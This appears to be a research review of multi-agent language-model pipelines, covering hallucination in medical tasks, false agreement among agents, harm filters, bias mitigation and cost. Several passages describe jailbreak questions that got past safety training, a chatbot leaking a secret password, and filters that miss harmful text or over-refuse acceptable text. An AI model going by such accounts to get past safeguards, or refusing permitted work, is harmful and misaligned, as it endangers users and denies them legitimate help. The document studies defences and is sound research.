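The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of pipeline. A single agent hallucinated 15.3% of its claims with GPT-5.4-mini and 29.7% with Llama. Going from three agents to seven made a measurable difference in only one of 12 comparisons across the exam questions and discharge notes.

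Better models tended to hallucinate less. Across models, the correlation between task score and hallucination ranged from −0.82 to −0.97, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Among systems using the same model, it ranged from −0.82 to +0.94, although each correlation was based on only four systems. A clinic can therefore expect fewer invented reasons if it switches to a more accurate model, but not necessarily if it uses a pipeline to make its current model more accurate. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* similarly reports modest accuracy gains and persistent hallucinations.

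The mix of hallucinations can change even when the total doesn't fall. With DeepSeek, the panel reduced claims that the references contradicted from 5.6% to 4.9%, but claims that the references neither supported nor refuted rose from 14.7% to 17.4%. Claims of the second kind are counted as fabrications. They make up most of the exam figures above, and their rate is only an upper bound.

Other features of the experiment limit how far the results apply. Jang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, gave them no search tools and ran each combination once. They also let the single agent use less computation than the pipelines, which may explain the pipelines' better task scores, as tests of discussion between agents that equalized computation suggest.

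### Replacing the final agent

To find out what determines the hallucination rate, Jang and colleagues kept the drafts from the layered hierarchy and changed only the model that combined them. The table shows what share of the claims in the exam explanations contradicted the references.

| Model that wrote the drafts | GPT-5.4-mini as final agent | Llama-3.2-3B as final agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
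| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.4% | 14.8% |

Replacing Llama with GPT-5.4-mini as the final agent cut contradicted claims from 14.8% to 4.4%, but GPT-5.4-mini's rate was 4.2% when it answered alone. Six earlier calls to Llama didn't lower the rate for the other models either. DeepSeek's rate was 6.0% as the final agent and 5.6% alone, and Qwen's was 11.1% and 9.0%. The final agent also saw the original question, so it could largely ignore Llama's drafts.

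When Llama combined GPT-5.4-mini's drafts, its rate of invented statements was as low as when a stronger model wrote the final answer. Llama may have copied sound claims that it couldn't have produced itself. Rates were high only when both the drafts and the final answer came from weaker models. A clinic that already has access to the stronger model could simply let it answer alone.

### Which models can use a correction?

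In all three pipelines, some agents have to improve on text written by the same model. Jang and colleagues therefore tested how well each model could use criticism. When the judge had found hallucinations in the single agent's answer, they listed the faulty claims and asked the same model to answer again. For a contradicted exam claim, they also quoted the passage that refuted it.

GPT-5.4-mini cut contradicted exam claims by 53%, from 4.2% to 2.0%, and fabricated claims by 33%. DeepSeek cut contradicted claims by 31% and fabricated claims by 16%. Qwen reduced only contradicted claims, by 19%, and Llama made no measurable improvement. Llama also introduced the most new contradictions between its own claims when it rewrote an answer.

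The next table compares these results with the pipelines' effect. The middle column averages each model's nine comparisons with a single agent, and the last column averages the three kinds of hallucination that were common enough to compare.

| Model | Change in hallucination with a pipeline | Change after seeing its own errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 points | −2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | +0.2 points | −1.8 points |
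| Qwen3-32B | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.7 points | +0.3 points |

The four models rank in the same order in both columns, which fits the idea that a pipeline helps only models that can act on criticism. But the orders would match by chance one time in 24, and a generally better model would probably do well on both tests anyway.

The corrections may also look more effective than they were. Jang and colleagues reran only the answers with known errors and counted the rest as unchanged. Because a model's answers vary, a second try at these would probably contain fewer errors even without feedback. They don't report a rerun without feedback, which would have measured this effect. In a real pipeline, the agents would also have to find the errors themselves, which earlier research on self-correction found harder than correcting them.

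### When agents agree for bad reasons

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined the conversations between agents, since a pipeline's final answers don't show how errors survive several rounds of review. They ran six published medical systems on three sets of text questions and three of questions about medical images, using four models for each type, or 14,400 cases in total. A separate agent running on Gemini 3 Flash looked for ten kinds of failure without interfering.

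The auditor found misread or invented facts in 16.6% of cases, usually when an agent first read the case. In one case, an agent chose the right answer about a pathology image but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp. Later agents built on that mistake and unanimously settled on a wrong answer. In another, three specialists chose the same option, which a vote would have counted as full agreement, but they used incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The agent that combined their views described the conflict as a difference in terminology.

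| Failure | Share of audited cases |
| --- | --- |
| Agents repeated their first views without adding or correcting anything | 98.4% |
| An agent didn't use the specialist knowledge its role called for | 42.7% |
| The decision relied on an agent's role or style instead of the evidence | 28.8% |
| The system contradicted its own earlier round | 18.5% |
| The decision ignored conflicts between the agents' reasons | 5.5% |
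| A wrong majority overrode a correct minority | 5.1% |

The first figure is less alarming than it looks because one instance anywhere in a conversation was enough to count the case, and agents that start with the right answer may have nothing to correct. Reliance on an agent's role or style rose from 35% the first time a system combined its agents' views to 69% the third time. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias strengthens over the rounds. However, several of the systems stop once their agents agree, so the later rounds contain mostly disputed cases.

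The auditor also makes mistakes. In a validation sample, medical experts confirmed 13 of the 20 hallucinations it had flagged and found 2 more among 20 instances it had cleared. More importantly, Zhu and colleagues don't report a hallucination rate for a single model, so their audit can't show whether a pipeline ends up with more false claims than a single call would. It is still good evidence that agents often fail to remove an early error.

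Zhu and colleagues compared the accuracy of multi-agent systems with that of a single model, and their results were less favorable to multi-agent systems than those of Jang and colleagues. The multi-agent systems scored higher in 57 of 144 comparisons, the same in 17 and lower in 70, with an average loss of about 0.4 percentage points. One possible reason is that Zhu and colleagues left the models' reasoning modes on, so a single call could already do some of the extra agents' work.

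### A stroke pipeline that reduced both kinds of error

In a clinical study of stroke treatment, accuracy rose and hallucination fell together. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, tested a pipeline on hospital records and published case reports. One agent summarizes the case, a second works through four steps based on clinical guidelines, and a third restricts the answer to four options: clot-dissolving drugs, mechanical removal of the clot, standard medical care, or a diagnosis other than ischemic stroke.

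On average across the models, the share of cases with at least one hallucination fell from 33.6% to 20.6%, and the share with an important omission fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. Since omissions also fell, the drop in hallucinations didn't come just from leaving out more information. Treatment accuracy rose with every model, for example from 68.5% to 83.0% with DeepSeek-R1.

These gains are compatible with the results from panels and discussions because the agents in this pipeline follow a set procedure instead of debating or voting. They receive a short list of permitted answers and a procedure based on guidelines, neither of which the single model had. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the summaries for every model, so the weaker models had help from a stronger one.

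Yan and colleagues tested the parts separately, but only for accuracy. On average, the four guideline steps added 6.3 percentage points to treatment accuracy, the fixed options added 3.8 and the summary added 0.6. A single prompt could contain both the steps and the options, so much of the benefit might not require several agents. It is unknown whether such a prompt would also reduce hallucination.

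Supplying evidence also helped in two other medical systems. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) drafts a summary of a patient's record, checks each sentence against the record and revises only the sentences with weak support. Piya and Beheshti report that its summaries were more factually consistent than a plain model's. *VeriSim* (2026) tests medical AI with simulated patients, who sometimes report symptoms that aren't in their case. Hallucinations occurred in 24.2% of conversations without a check, 17.8% with a check that relied on prompting alone and 6.7% with one that retrieved evidence. The agent that checked the evidence ran on the same model as the simulated patient, so the drop can't be due to a stronger checking model.

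## Do these pipelines reduce harmful output?

Harmful text is often easier to judge than hallucination, which usually takes evidence to check. If a leaflet insults patients for being overweight, an inspector can catch it with only the leaflet and a written policy. Dangerous advice is a partial exception, since an inspector may need the fact sheet to notice that a dose is ten times too high.

Harmful output is also simpler to fix than hallucination. A reviewer that finds a wrong dose has to supply the right one, but a pipeline can just withhold a harmful draft. However, a false alarm blocks acceptable text, such as a leaflet that correctly warns about overdoses, so judging a pipeline requires both the share of harmful texts that get through and the over-refusal rate.

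### How many inspectors must object?

Suppose three inspectors read each draft. Each misses 20% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones, independently of the others. If any single flag blocks a draft, a harmful text gets through only when all three miss it, and an acceptable text gets through only when none of them flags it:

misses = 0.2³ = 0.008

false alarms = 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143

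If two inspectors must agree, the figures are

misses = (3 × 0.2² × 0.8) + 0.2³ = 0.104

false alarms = (3 × 0.05² × 0.95) + 0.05³ = 0.007

Real inspectors make some of the same errors, so the last two columns of the table show the results if all three give the same verdict on 60% of texts and judge the rest independently.

| Rule for blocking | Misses, independent | False alarms, independent | Misses, shared errors | False alarms, shared errors |
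| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One inspector alone | 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of three flags | 0.8% | 14.3% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| Two of three flag | 10.4% | 0.7% | 16.2% | 3.3% |
| All three flag | 48.8% | 0.01% | 31.5% | 3.0% |

When inspectors share errors, every rule performs more like a single inspector. Under the any-flag rule, misses rise fifteenfold while false alarms fall. Misses and false alarms both rise under the two-of-three rule, but they remain less frequent than with one inspector.

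The best rule also depends on how rare harmful text is. If 100 of 100,000 drafts are harmful and errors are independent, the any-flag rule blocks 99 harmful drafts and about 14,200 acceptable ones. The two-of-three rule blocks 90 harmful drafts and about 720 acceptable ones. The any-flag rule therefore stops roughly ten more harmful drafts but also blocks about 13,500 more acceptable ones. That could be worthwhile if the harm is grave or a person can quickly release the acceptable drafts, but probably not for a leaflet service.

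### Trying again after an objection

A pipeline can also replace a rejected draft with a new one, so that a false alarm leads to another attempt instead of leaving the user without an answer. The idea predates today's agents. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) includes a method that samples several texts and keeps the one that a scoring function rates best. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2024) replaces the scoring function with a vote. A generator writes a reply, n checkers judge it separately, and the generator starts again if at least k of them object.

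If each checker approves a given kind of reply with probability a, the chance that the reply gets through is the chance of fewer than k objections:

P = Σ C(n, i) (1 − a)ⁱ aⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k − 1

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i checkers object. The share of released replies that are bad is then

failure rate = b × P(bad) ÷ [b × P(bad) + (1 − b) × P(good)]

where b is the share of bad replies before checking. (The paper's printed formula for P swaps approvals and objections, but its prediction for the experiment below matches the version here.)

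Watts and Sokol tested this on a customer service chatbot that had a secret staff password. One customer message got the bot to leak information about the password in 11 of 50 replies. A checker running on a similar GPT-3.5 model approved 18.4% of the leaks and objected to 4.7% of the safe replies, close to the rates in the example above. When six checkers reviewed each reply and four objections were needed to reject it, 32 of 1,000 released replies (3.2%) contained a leak, compared with about 22% without checkers. Only one of the 137 rejected replies was safe. Based on the paper's cost estimates, each released reply cost about 11 times as much as an unchecked one.

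The paper predicts a failure rate of 2.2% for this test if all leaks are equally easy to spot, and 4.2% if each of the 50 sample replies has its own approval rate. The second prediction is higher because it accounts for errors that checkers share, as some leaks fool most of them. Each tenfold cut in failures adds 3.5 times the cost of an unchecked reply in the first calculation and 13.4 times in the second.

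Watts and Sokol extrapolate from the second calculation to a failure rate of one in a trillion at about 160 times the basic cost. Eleven sample leaks are too few to support that prediction. If one reply in 1,000 contained a leak that every checker approved, adding checkers could not bring the failure rate below about 0.1%. The experiment also repeated one customer message, so it doesn't show how well the checkers would handle other messages.

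### One, two or three inspecting agents

*AutoDefense* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the inspection of a reply among agents. In the three-agent version, one agent works out the intention behind the reply, a second guesses what request could have produced it, and a third decides whether to release it or substitute a refusal. In the two-agent version, one agent does both analyses, and in the one-agent version, a single prompt covers all three steps. When there are several agents, a coordinating agent passes messages between them.

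The test used 390 harmful questions, worded to get past GPT-3.5's safety training, and 1,000 ordinary requests with acceptable replies. Without a filter, GPT-3.5 gave a harmful answer in 55.7% of attempts. The table covers six of the nine models that Zeng and colleagues used as inspectors. It shows how often a harmful answer still reached the user and how often the filter blocked an acceptable reply.

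| Inspecting model | Harmful, 1 agent | Harmful, 2 agents | Harmful, 3 agents | Blocked, 1 agent | Blocked, 2 agents | Blocked, 3 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.4% | 12.9% | 14.0% | 4.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10.9% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 17.2% | 40.3% | 37.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4% | 8.8% | 8.0% | 9.2% | 6.6% | 6.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.7% | 10.9% | 6.1% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 13.1% |
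| Mixtral 8x7B | 11.6% | 14.1% | 12.8% | 2.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 13.3% | 18.2% | 22.3% | 37.8% | 5.2% | 2.4% |

The paper's headline result is the fall from 55.7% to 8.0% with Llama 2 13B. But a single agent lowered the rate to 9.4%, so using three added little. Llama 2 13B is also one of only two models with which three agents made fewer errors of both kinds than one agent. With the remaining seven models, one error rate fell and the other rose, much as happens when a designer changes how many flags are needed to block a text. Some of these trade-offs were good, such as Vicuna 7B's, but splitting the work seems mostly to have changed how strict the filter was.

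The three-agent version took 7.0 seconds per check, and the one-agent version took 2.8. Running the one-agent version three separate times would take about 8.4 seconds, so a vote among those three results would be a natural comparison that takes a similar amount of time.

Zeng and colleagues also added Llama Guard, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, as a fourth agent alongside the Llama 2 7B agents. False alarms fell from 37.3% to 6.8%, but harmful answers rose from 3.1% to 11.1%. A single Llama 2 7B agent let through about as many harmful answers and raised well over twice as many false alarms. In this case, adding a different kind of model helped more than giving the same model more roles.

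All of these models are now old. *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models and attempts to misuse them have changed rapidly since AutoDefense, so newer tests are important.

### Bias that a block can't remove

Social bias is harder to handle by blocking output. If a model relies on stereotypes about older people, refusing every question that mentions them would also be unfair, so the pipeline has to change the answer.

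BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, tests for such stereotypes. In one story, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book an Uber, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. One version doesn't give the answer, so the right choice is "can't be determined." Another version adds that the grandson was struggling with the app. A common bias score for the unclear version is

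bias = (stereotyped answers − opposite answers) ÷ all answers

A model that always chooses "can't be determined" gets a perfect bias score of 0, so the score means little without the model's accuracy on questions that do have an answer. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Mitigating Social Bias in Large Language Models* that one anti-bias instruction cut Llama 3 8B's bias by 86%, but the model then answered only 4.2% of those questions correctly.

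The MOMA pipeline changes the question before the model answers it. One agent replaces the words that identify social groups with symbols. In a second version, another agent adds positive adjectives to balance the groups. On BBQ, MOMA reduced bias by up to 87.7% and lowered accuracy by at most 6.8%. Ordinary debate slightly increased bias and cost 12.9 times as much as one answer with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 5.5 times for MOMA.

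Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, had more success with discussion. One model answers as a member of each group in the question, such as a grandfather and a grandson, and as a neutral member of the public. The three personas revise their answers over three rounds, and the model then gives a final answer without a persona, for a total of 13 calls per question. The table averages the results for the unclear and clear BBQ questions.

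| Method | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Bias, 8B | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 70B | Bias, 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 75.0% | 0.074 | 89.3% | 0.031 |
| Self-consistency | 77.4% | 0.076 | 92.7% | 0.030 |
| Ordinary debate | 83.2% | 0.076 | 90.4% | 0.009 |
| Personas | 89.1% | 0.058 | 92.8% | 0.005 |

The personas also beat a vote of 15 answers from the 8B model, which Chen and colleagues say takes more compute. Discussion rarely beats a vote that uses the same compute, but a vote selects the most common answer, which may be the stereotype if the model is biased. On the unclear questions, voting raised the 8B model's bias from 0.078 to 0.088.

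The neutral persona may explain much of the gain. Without it, the 8B model's accuracy fell to 77.8% and its bias rose to 0.075, almost the same as with self-consistency. A vote among several neutral personas would show whether the discussion was necessary.

Most of the 8B model's improvement came from recognizing when a story doesn't contain the answer. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 90.5% on the unclear questions and fell only slightly, from 90.0% to 87.6%, on the clear ones. Chen and colleagues report that bias fell by 82% with the 70B model, but that is compared with self-consistency that had no instruction to avoid bias. Compared with ordinary debate, the reduction was about 42%. Neither this study nor MOMA tested longer writing, where a stereotype might appear in the choice of examples or in what a text leaves out.

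### A guardrail in a medical conversation

A policy can also forbid text that would be helpful if it came from someone else. Google's g-AMIE interviews patients before a doctor takes over, and it is not allowed to give them a diagnosis or treatment advice, even if the advice is correct. It has three agents, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). A dialogue agent asks the questions, and a guardrail agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. If the guardrail agent finds individual medical advice, it rewrites the reply, making up to three attempts. A third agent then writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient, which the doctor edits and approves.

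In 60 simulated cases with actors as patients, 90.0% of g-AMIE's consultations contained no individual medical advice. Under the same rule against giving such advice, the figure was 91.7% (one more consultation) for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 71.7% for doctors with little experience of independent practice. The doctors may have scored lower partly because the rule was unnatural for them.

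The guardrail doesn't seem to have made the interviews unhelpful. G-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. However, six of its 60 consultations broke the rule, and we can't tell from a comparison with people how much the guardrail agent contributed. The dialogue agent was also told to avoid advice, so the most useful baseline would be that agent without the guardrail.

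### Prompted inspectors and trained classifiers

Large AI companies usually rely on classifiers, models trained to give a text a harm score. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds them. People write rules listing permitted and restricted content, a language model generates examples of both, and a smaller model learns from the examples. One classifier checks the user's request. Another scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

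Sharma and colleagues compared this system with three prompted classifiers on content related to chemical weapons. The prompted classifiers ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model than the trained classifiers, and used instructions alone, step-by-step reasoning or 32 examples. The trained system did best on all three measures. In tests designed to defeat the safeguards, it cut the rate of harmful answers from 86% to less than 5%. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and by more on questions about chemistry. It also increased computation by 23.7%.

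This is good evidence that training helps, although the researchers set the trained system's thresholds using their own collection of attempts. It doesn't show whether several prompted agents would do better, because the study compared the trained system only with single prompted classifiers. In the AutoDefense tests, three prompted agents let through 8.0% of harmful attempts and Llama Guard let through 21.3%. But Llama Guard was a general classifier, whereas Anthropic trained its system for the exact policy in the test. Neither study compared several prompted agents with a classifier trained for the same policy.

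The trained system has since become much cheaper. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four designs.

| Design | Computation, relative to the first design | Refusals on production traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if the small one flags | 27.8% | 0.036% |
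| Probe first, classifier if the probe flags | 3.5% | 0.050% |

A probe is a simple calculation on the guarded model's internal activity. It adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the numbers the probe uses. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system combined the probe's and classifier's scores. *Exstill* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated the added computation at roughly 1% on an earlier Claude model.

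Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The improvement appears smaller in their table, where the rate falls from 0.073% to 0.05%, and the two intermediate designs refused even less. Computation fell by much more than the refusal rate did.

Combining a probe with a classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers, because the probe's judgments differed more from the classifier's than a second classifier's did. The researchers chose the combination weights using the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well. This supports using inspectors that work in different ways, especially since the probe needs far less compute than a second language model.

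If the probe fails to flag a harmful text, the classifier never checks it, because only suspicious texts go to the second stage. Designers therefore set the first stage to flag far more text than they want to block, and the second stage clears the false alarms. No such filter is perfect against determined users, so its measured success applies only to the attempts in the test.

Prompted agents are still useful because they are easier to update. A clinic can add a rule to an inspector's instructions in a minute, whereas a trained classifier needs new examples and training. The two can also be used together. According to *Exstill*, smaller and faster classifiers select content for OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, which then reasons about whether that content breaks a policy.

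### When the measure decides the result

A pipeline's success also depends on what the experimenters count as harm. AgentCTG's lower toxicity scores, for example, don't show whether its advice is less dangerous.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, tested eight automatic measures on the same replies from two Llama models. One researcher had labeled 48 of 1,040 replies as harmful. OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged 58 replies, but only 13 of them were among those 48. Its harm rate of 5.6% was still close to the researcher's 4.6%, because the 35 harmful replies it missed were roughly offset by the 45 others it flagged.

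The tool missed 35 replies partly because it has no category for misinformation, and 23 of them answered requests for it. It also scores each reply without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. A pipeline that replaced harmful drafts with explicit refusals could therefore appear to make its output worse when measured with this tool.

Searching for refusal phrases creates the opposite problem, because it counts any reply without one as harmful. This method missed only 7 of the 48 harmful replies but wrongly counted 27 harmless ones as harmful. A safe and useful answer to a dangerous request would count as harmful unless it included a refusal phrase, and a pipeline that refused everything would get a perfect score.

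The choice of measure can change which system looks safer. The human labels differed little between the two Llama models, with 4.2% of replies harmful for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. OpenAI's tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, while a classifier from the benchmark HarmBench gave 4.4% and 1.9%. A GPT-4o judge with written criteria for harm agreed best with the human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.21 for OpenAI's tool. Those labels reflect one person's judgment, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point, not the truth. It is therefore safer for a comparison of pipelines to state the criteria for harm, check the judge against human labels and report more than one measure.

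## What does a pipeline cost, and does it give people more control?

Even a pipeline that reduces false or harmful text may not be worth running, because it uses more tokens, costs more money, takes longer and may change how much time people spend on review. These don't all rise together. The leaflet pipeline makes twelve calls in four stages, and the three calls within each stage don't depend on one another. If each call takes five seconds, running each stage's calls at the same time takes 20 seconds, for the same token bill as running all twelve in turn, which takes a minute.

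People's time often costs far more than tokens. Suppose a single call costs 1 cent, the pipeline costs 12 cents, and a pharmacist who earns $60 an hour spends five minutes checking each leaflet. The cost per attempt is then $5.01 for the single call and $5.12 for the pipeline. The clinic can use only the leaflets that pass, however, so it should compare

cost per usable text = (model cost + review cost) ÷ share of texts that are usable

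If 60% of the single-call leaflets and 75% of the pipeline leaflets pass review, a usable leaflet costs $8.35 from the single call and $6.83 from the pipeline. If review were free, a usable leaflet from the pipeline would cost almost ten times as much as one from the single call, 16 cents compared with 1.7 cents.

In this example, the pipeline covers its cost if it raises the share of usable leaflets from 60% to just over 61%. But if reading the inspectors' reports added a little over a minute to each review, the pipeline would save nothing even if 75% of leaflets were usable.

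### The price of avoiding a hallucination

Few studies publish both costs and hallucination rates. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, reports both for six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The agents answered 1,317 factual questions and read each other's answers over five rounds. One version added verification, which checks each claim against outside evidence. The full version also gave less weight to agents with many failed claims and switched off the worst ones.

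| System | Tokens | Delay | Cost per 100 questions | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 512 | 1.8 s | 0.42 | 12.6% |
| Six agents | 3,072 | 7.6 s | 2.51 | 11.8% |
| Six agents with verification | 3,640 | 9.4 s | 3.18 | 9.4% |
| Full version | 3,384 | 8.7 s | 2.94 | 8.1% |

The paper doesn't name a currency. If the rate were the share of answers containing a hallucination, each hallucination avoided would cost

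without verification: (2.51 − 0.42) ÷ (12.6 − 11.8) = 2.61

with verification: (3.18 − 0.42) ÷ (12.6 − 9.4) = 0.86

But Jamshidi defines the rate as the share of claims that are hallucinated. The agents' answers averaged 2.7 claims, so 100 answers would contain about 269. If the final answers were about as long, each false claim avoided would cost about 0.97 without verification and 0.32 with it.

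On either definition, verification is better value. Adding it to the six agents costs 0.67 more per 100 questions and lowers the rate by 2.4 points. That is three times the reduction from the other five agents, at a third of their price. The table has no row for one agent with verification, so we can't tell whether those five agents were needed. It also has no baseline with the same budget, such as a vote among six independent answers.

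The table's costs may be too low. The single agent's 512 tokens equal the maximum length of one answer, so 3,072 tokens would cover six answers of that length, but five rounds with six agents would produce 30. If the table covers only one round, a full discussion would cost at least 12.6 per 100 questions, and each hallucination avoided would cost about 15 instead of 2.61, still counting by answer.

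The rates are also hard to apply to an ordinary service. The 11.8% figure matches Jamshidi's results for a system under attack, with false claims planted among the agents. Without an attack, the rate for six undefended agents was 1.8% in one table and 0.6% in another. A clinic whose system wasn't under attack would have far fewer hallucinations to avoid, so each one would probably cost more to remove.

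In a separate test of the number of rounds, undefended agents hallucinated 8.2% of claims after one round, 11.8% after five and 16.1% after ten. In the first round, no agent has read another's answer. Stopping after that round gave a lower rate than running five rounds with verification, so skipping the discussion may be the improvement that needs the least compute in this study.

### What larger teams spend

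Anthropic's Research tool has a lead agent that plans a search and other agents that carry out parts of it at the same time. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Coleman (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*, reports a later estimate from the company that several agents use three to ten times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks. The extra tokens go to copying background material into each agent's prompt, sending messages and summarizing work for the next agent.

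In passages that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic reports that a multi-agent system led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher on an internal research test than Opus 4 alone. Running searches in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%, so a system can use many more tokens and still finish sooner. But Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance in its analysis of a browsing test. The multi-agent system's advantage may come largely from using more tokens, and the published comparison doesn't give the single agent the same number.

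Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to hold the budget fixed. They compared a single agent with four team designs on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and programming, using nine models for a total of 260 combinations. In the table, a turn is one step of reasoning and response, and the last column shows successes per token, with the single agent set to 100.

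| Design | Success rate | Turns per task | Successes per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 100 |
| Separate agents, answers joined together | 37.0% | 11.4 | 63 |
| Agents that discuss | 47.7% | 26.1 | 35 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 32 |
| Coordinator and discussion | 45.2% | 44.3 | 20 |

The teams needed 58% to 515% more turns than the single agent, and none was much more successful. The separate agents did worst, but the system joined their answers without comparing them, so this isn't evidence against voting.

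The token figures conflict with part of the study's description. Kim, Gu and colleagues say that every design had the same total number of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial. If total token use had been equal, designs with similar success rates would also have had similar success per token. But they also describe the overhead as 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's token budget, so the matching probably didn't cover everything the agents read and wrote.

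The effect of using several agents also varied widely between tasks. Across all tasks and designs, the mean change in performance compared with one agent was −0.3%, but results ranged from an 80.8% improvement to a 70.0% loss. The largest gain was in financial analysis, where agents could study company filings, news and operations separately. The largest loss was in a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the one before. Agents there used tokens on "subtasks" such as looking up a recipe that one agent could find instantly. A 150-word leaflet has little writing to divide, although several agents can check different criteria at once.

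Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. This is a useful warning for anyone starting with a strong model, but 45% isn't a firm limit. On one set of office tasks, a single agent scored 62.9% and a group of agents that talked to each other scored 66.4%. The effect also lost statistical significance when the researchers accounted for results from the same set of tasks being related.

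Larger teams cost even more. A curve fitted to the results predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents. But the total number of tokens, which is what the user pays for, kept rising as the team grew.

### Discussing only the doubtful cases

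A pipeline can save money by starting with a cheap method and using an expensive one only when it seems necessary. The small classifiers that decide which texts a larger one will read work this way, and so could a vote that leads to discussion only when the voters disagree. (Caching is another way to save.)

In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) tested whether disagreement is a good signal. They gave two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, 300 questions that require facts from several documents. Each model answered once, voted three times, and debated with a copy of itself under a moderator. Every method had a limit of 960 output tokens per question.

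That limit didn't equalize cost because it didn't count input tokens. The debate's seven calls used about 14,000 input tokens per question and the three votes used about 6,000, so a debate cost 2.4 times as much as the three votes combined.

Always choosing whichever of the three methods had the right answer would have raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points over each model's best single method. No real system can do that without knowing the answers. The table shows how informative the votes were for Llama.

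| Result of the three votes | Questions | Vote right | Debate right | Wrong answers repaired by debate | Right answers damaged by debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All agree | 127 | 52% | 51% | 17 | 18 |
| Two agree | 99 | 43% | 40% | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | 16% | 35% | 16 | 2 |

Debate gained most when all three votes differed, because it had few right answers to damage (about 12 in the last row, compared with 66 in the first). It repaired about a quarter of the wrong answers in every row (28%, 25% and 26%). Disagreement is therefore a sign that debate is fairly safe, but not that it will repair a larger share of wrong answers. Ministral showed the same pattern more weakly.

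Debate corrected Llama's vote on 47 questions, 31 (66%) of which were in the first two rows. The paper's abstract describes all 31 as unanimous errors, but only 17 were. The other 14 votes were split two to one.

Debating only when all three votes differed raised accuracy by 1.3 points over the best single method for Llama and by 1.7 for Ministral. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance. Hu and colleagues estimate that this approach costs $16.19 per 10,000 questions with Llama, compared with $31.94 for debating every question. The $16.19 figure assumes 3.6 calls per question. But three votes on every question and seven more calls on a quarter of them average about 4.7 calls, which would cost roughly $21. This would save about a third of the cost of debating every question, rather than half.

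### Changing one rule at a time

A higher cost may be acceptable if the pipeline gives people more control over the text. The clinic could make its reading-age rule stricter by editing one inspector's instructions without changing the writer's. A pharmacist could correct a draft before the vote. Staff could check the pipeline's log to see which agent introduced a wrong dose and which one approved it. A single call puts all the rules in one prompt and usually produces only the finished leaflet.

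These are advantages, but people can also edit a single prompt and its output. None of the studies here measures whether a pipeline helps people get the text they want faster, though they do show how often a pipeline's parts interfere with one another.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) classifies failures into 14 types, based on a close reading of 150 records of multi-agent runs. The types fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Annotators agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.88). The full collection contains more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks. The last two groups matter directly for control, because a rule that works inside one agent can still fail when another agent misreads that agent's output or nobody checks the result.

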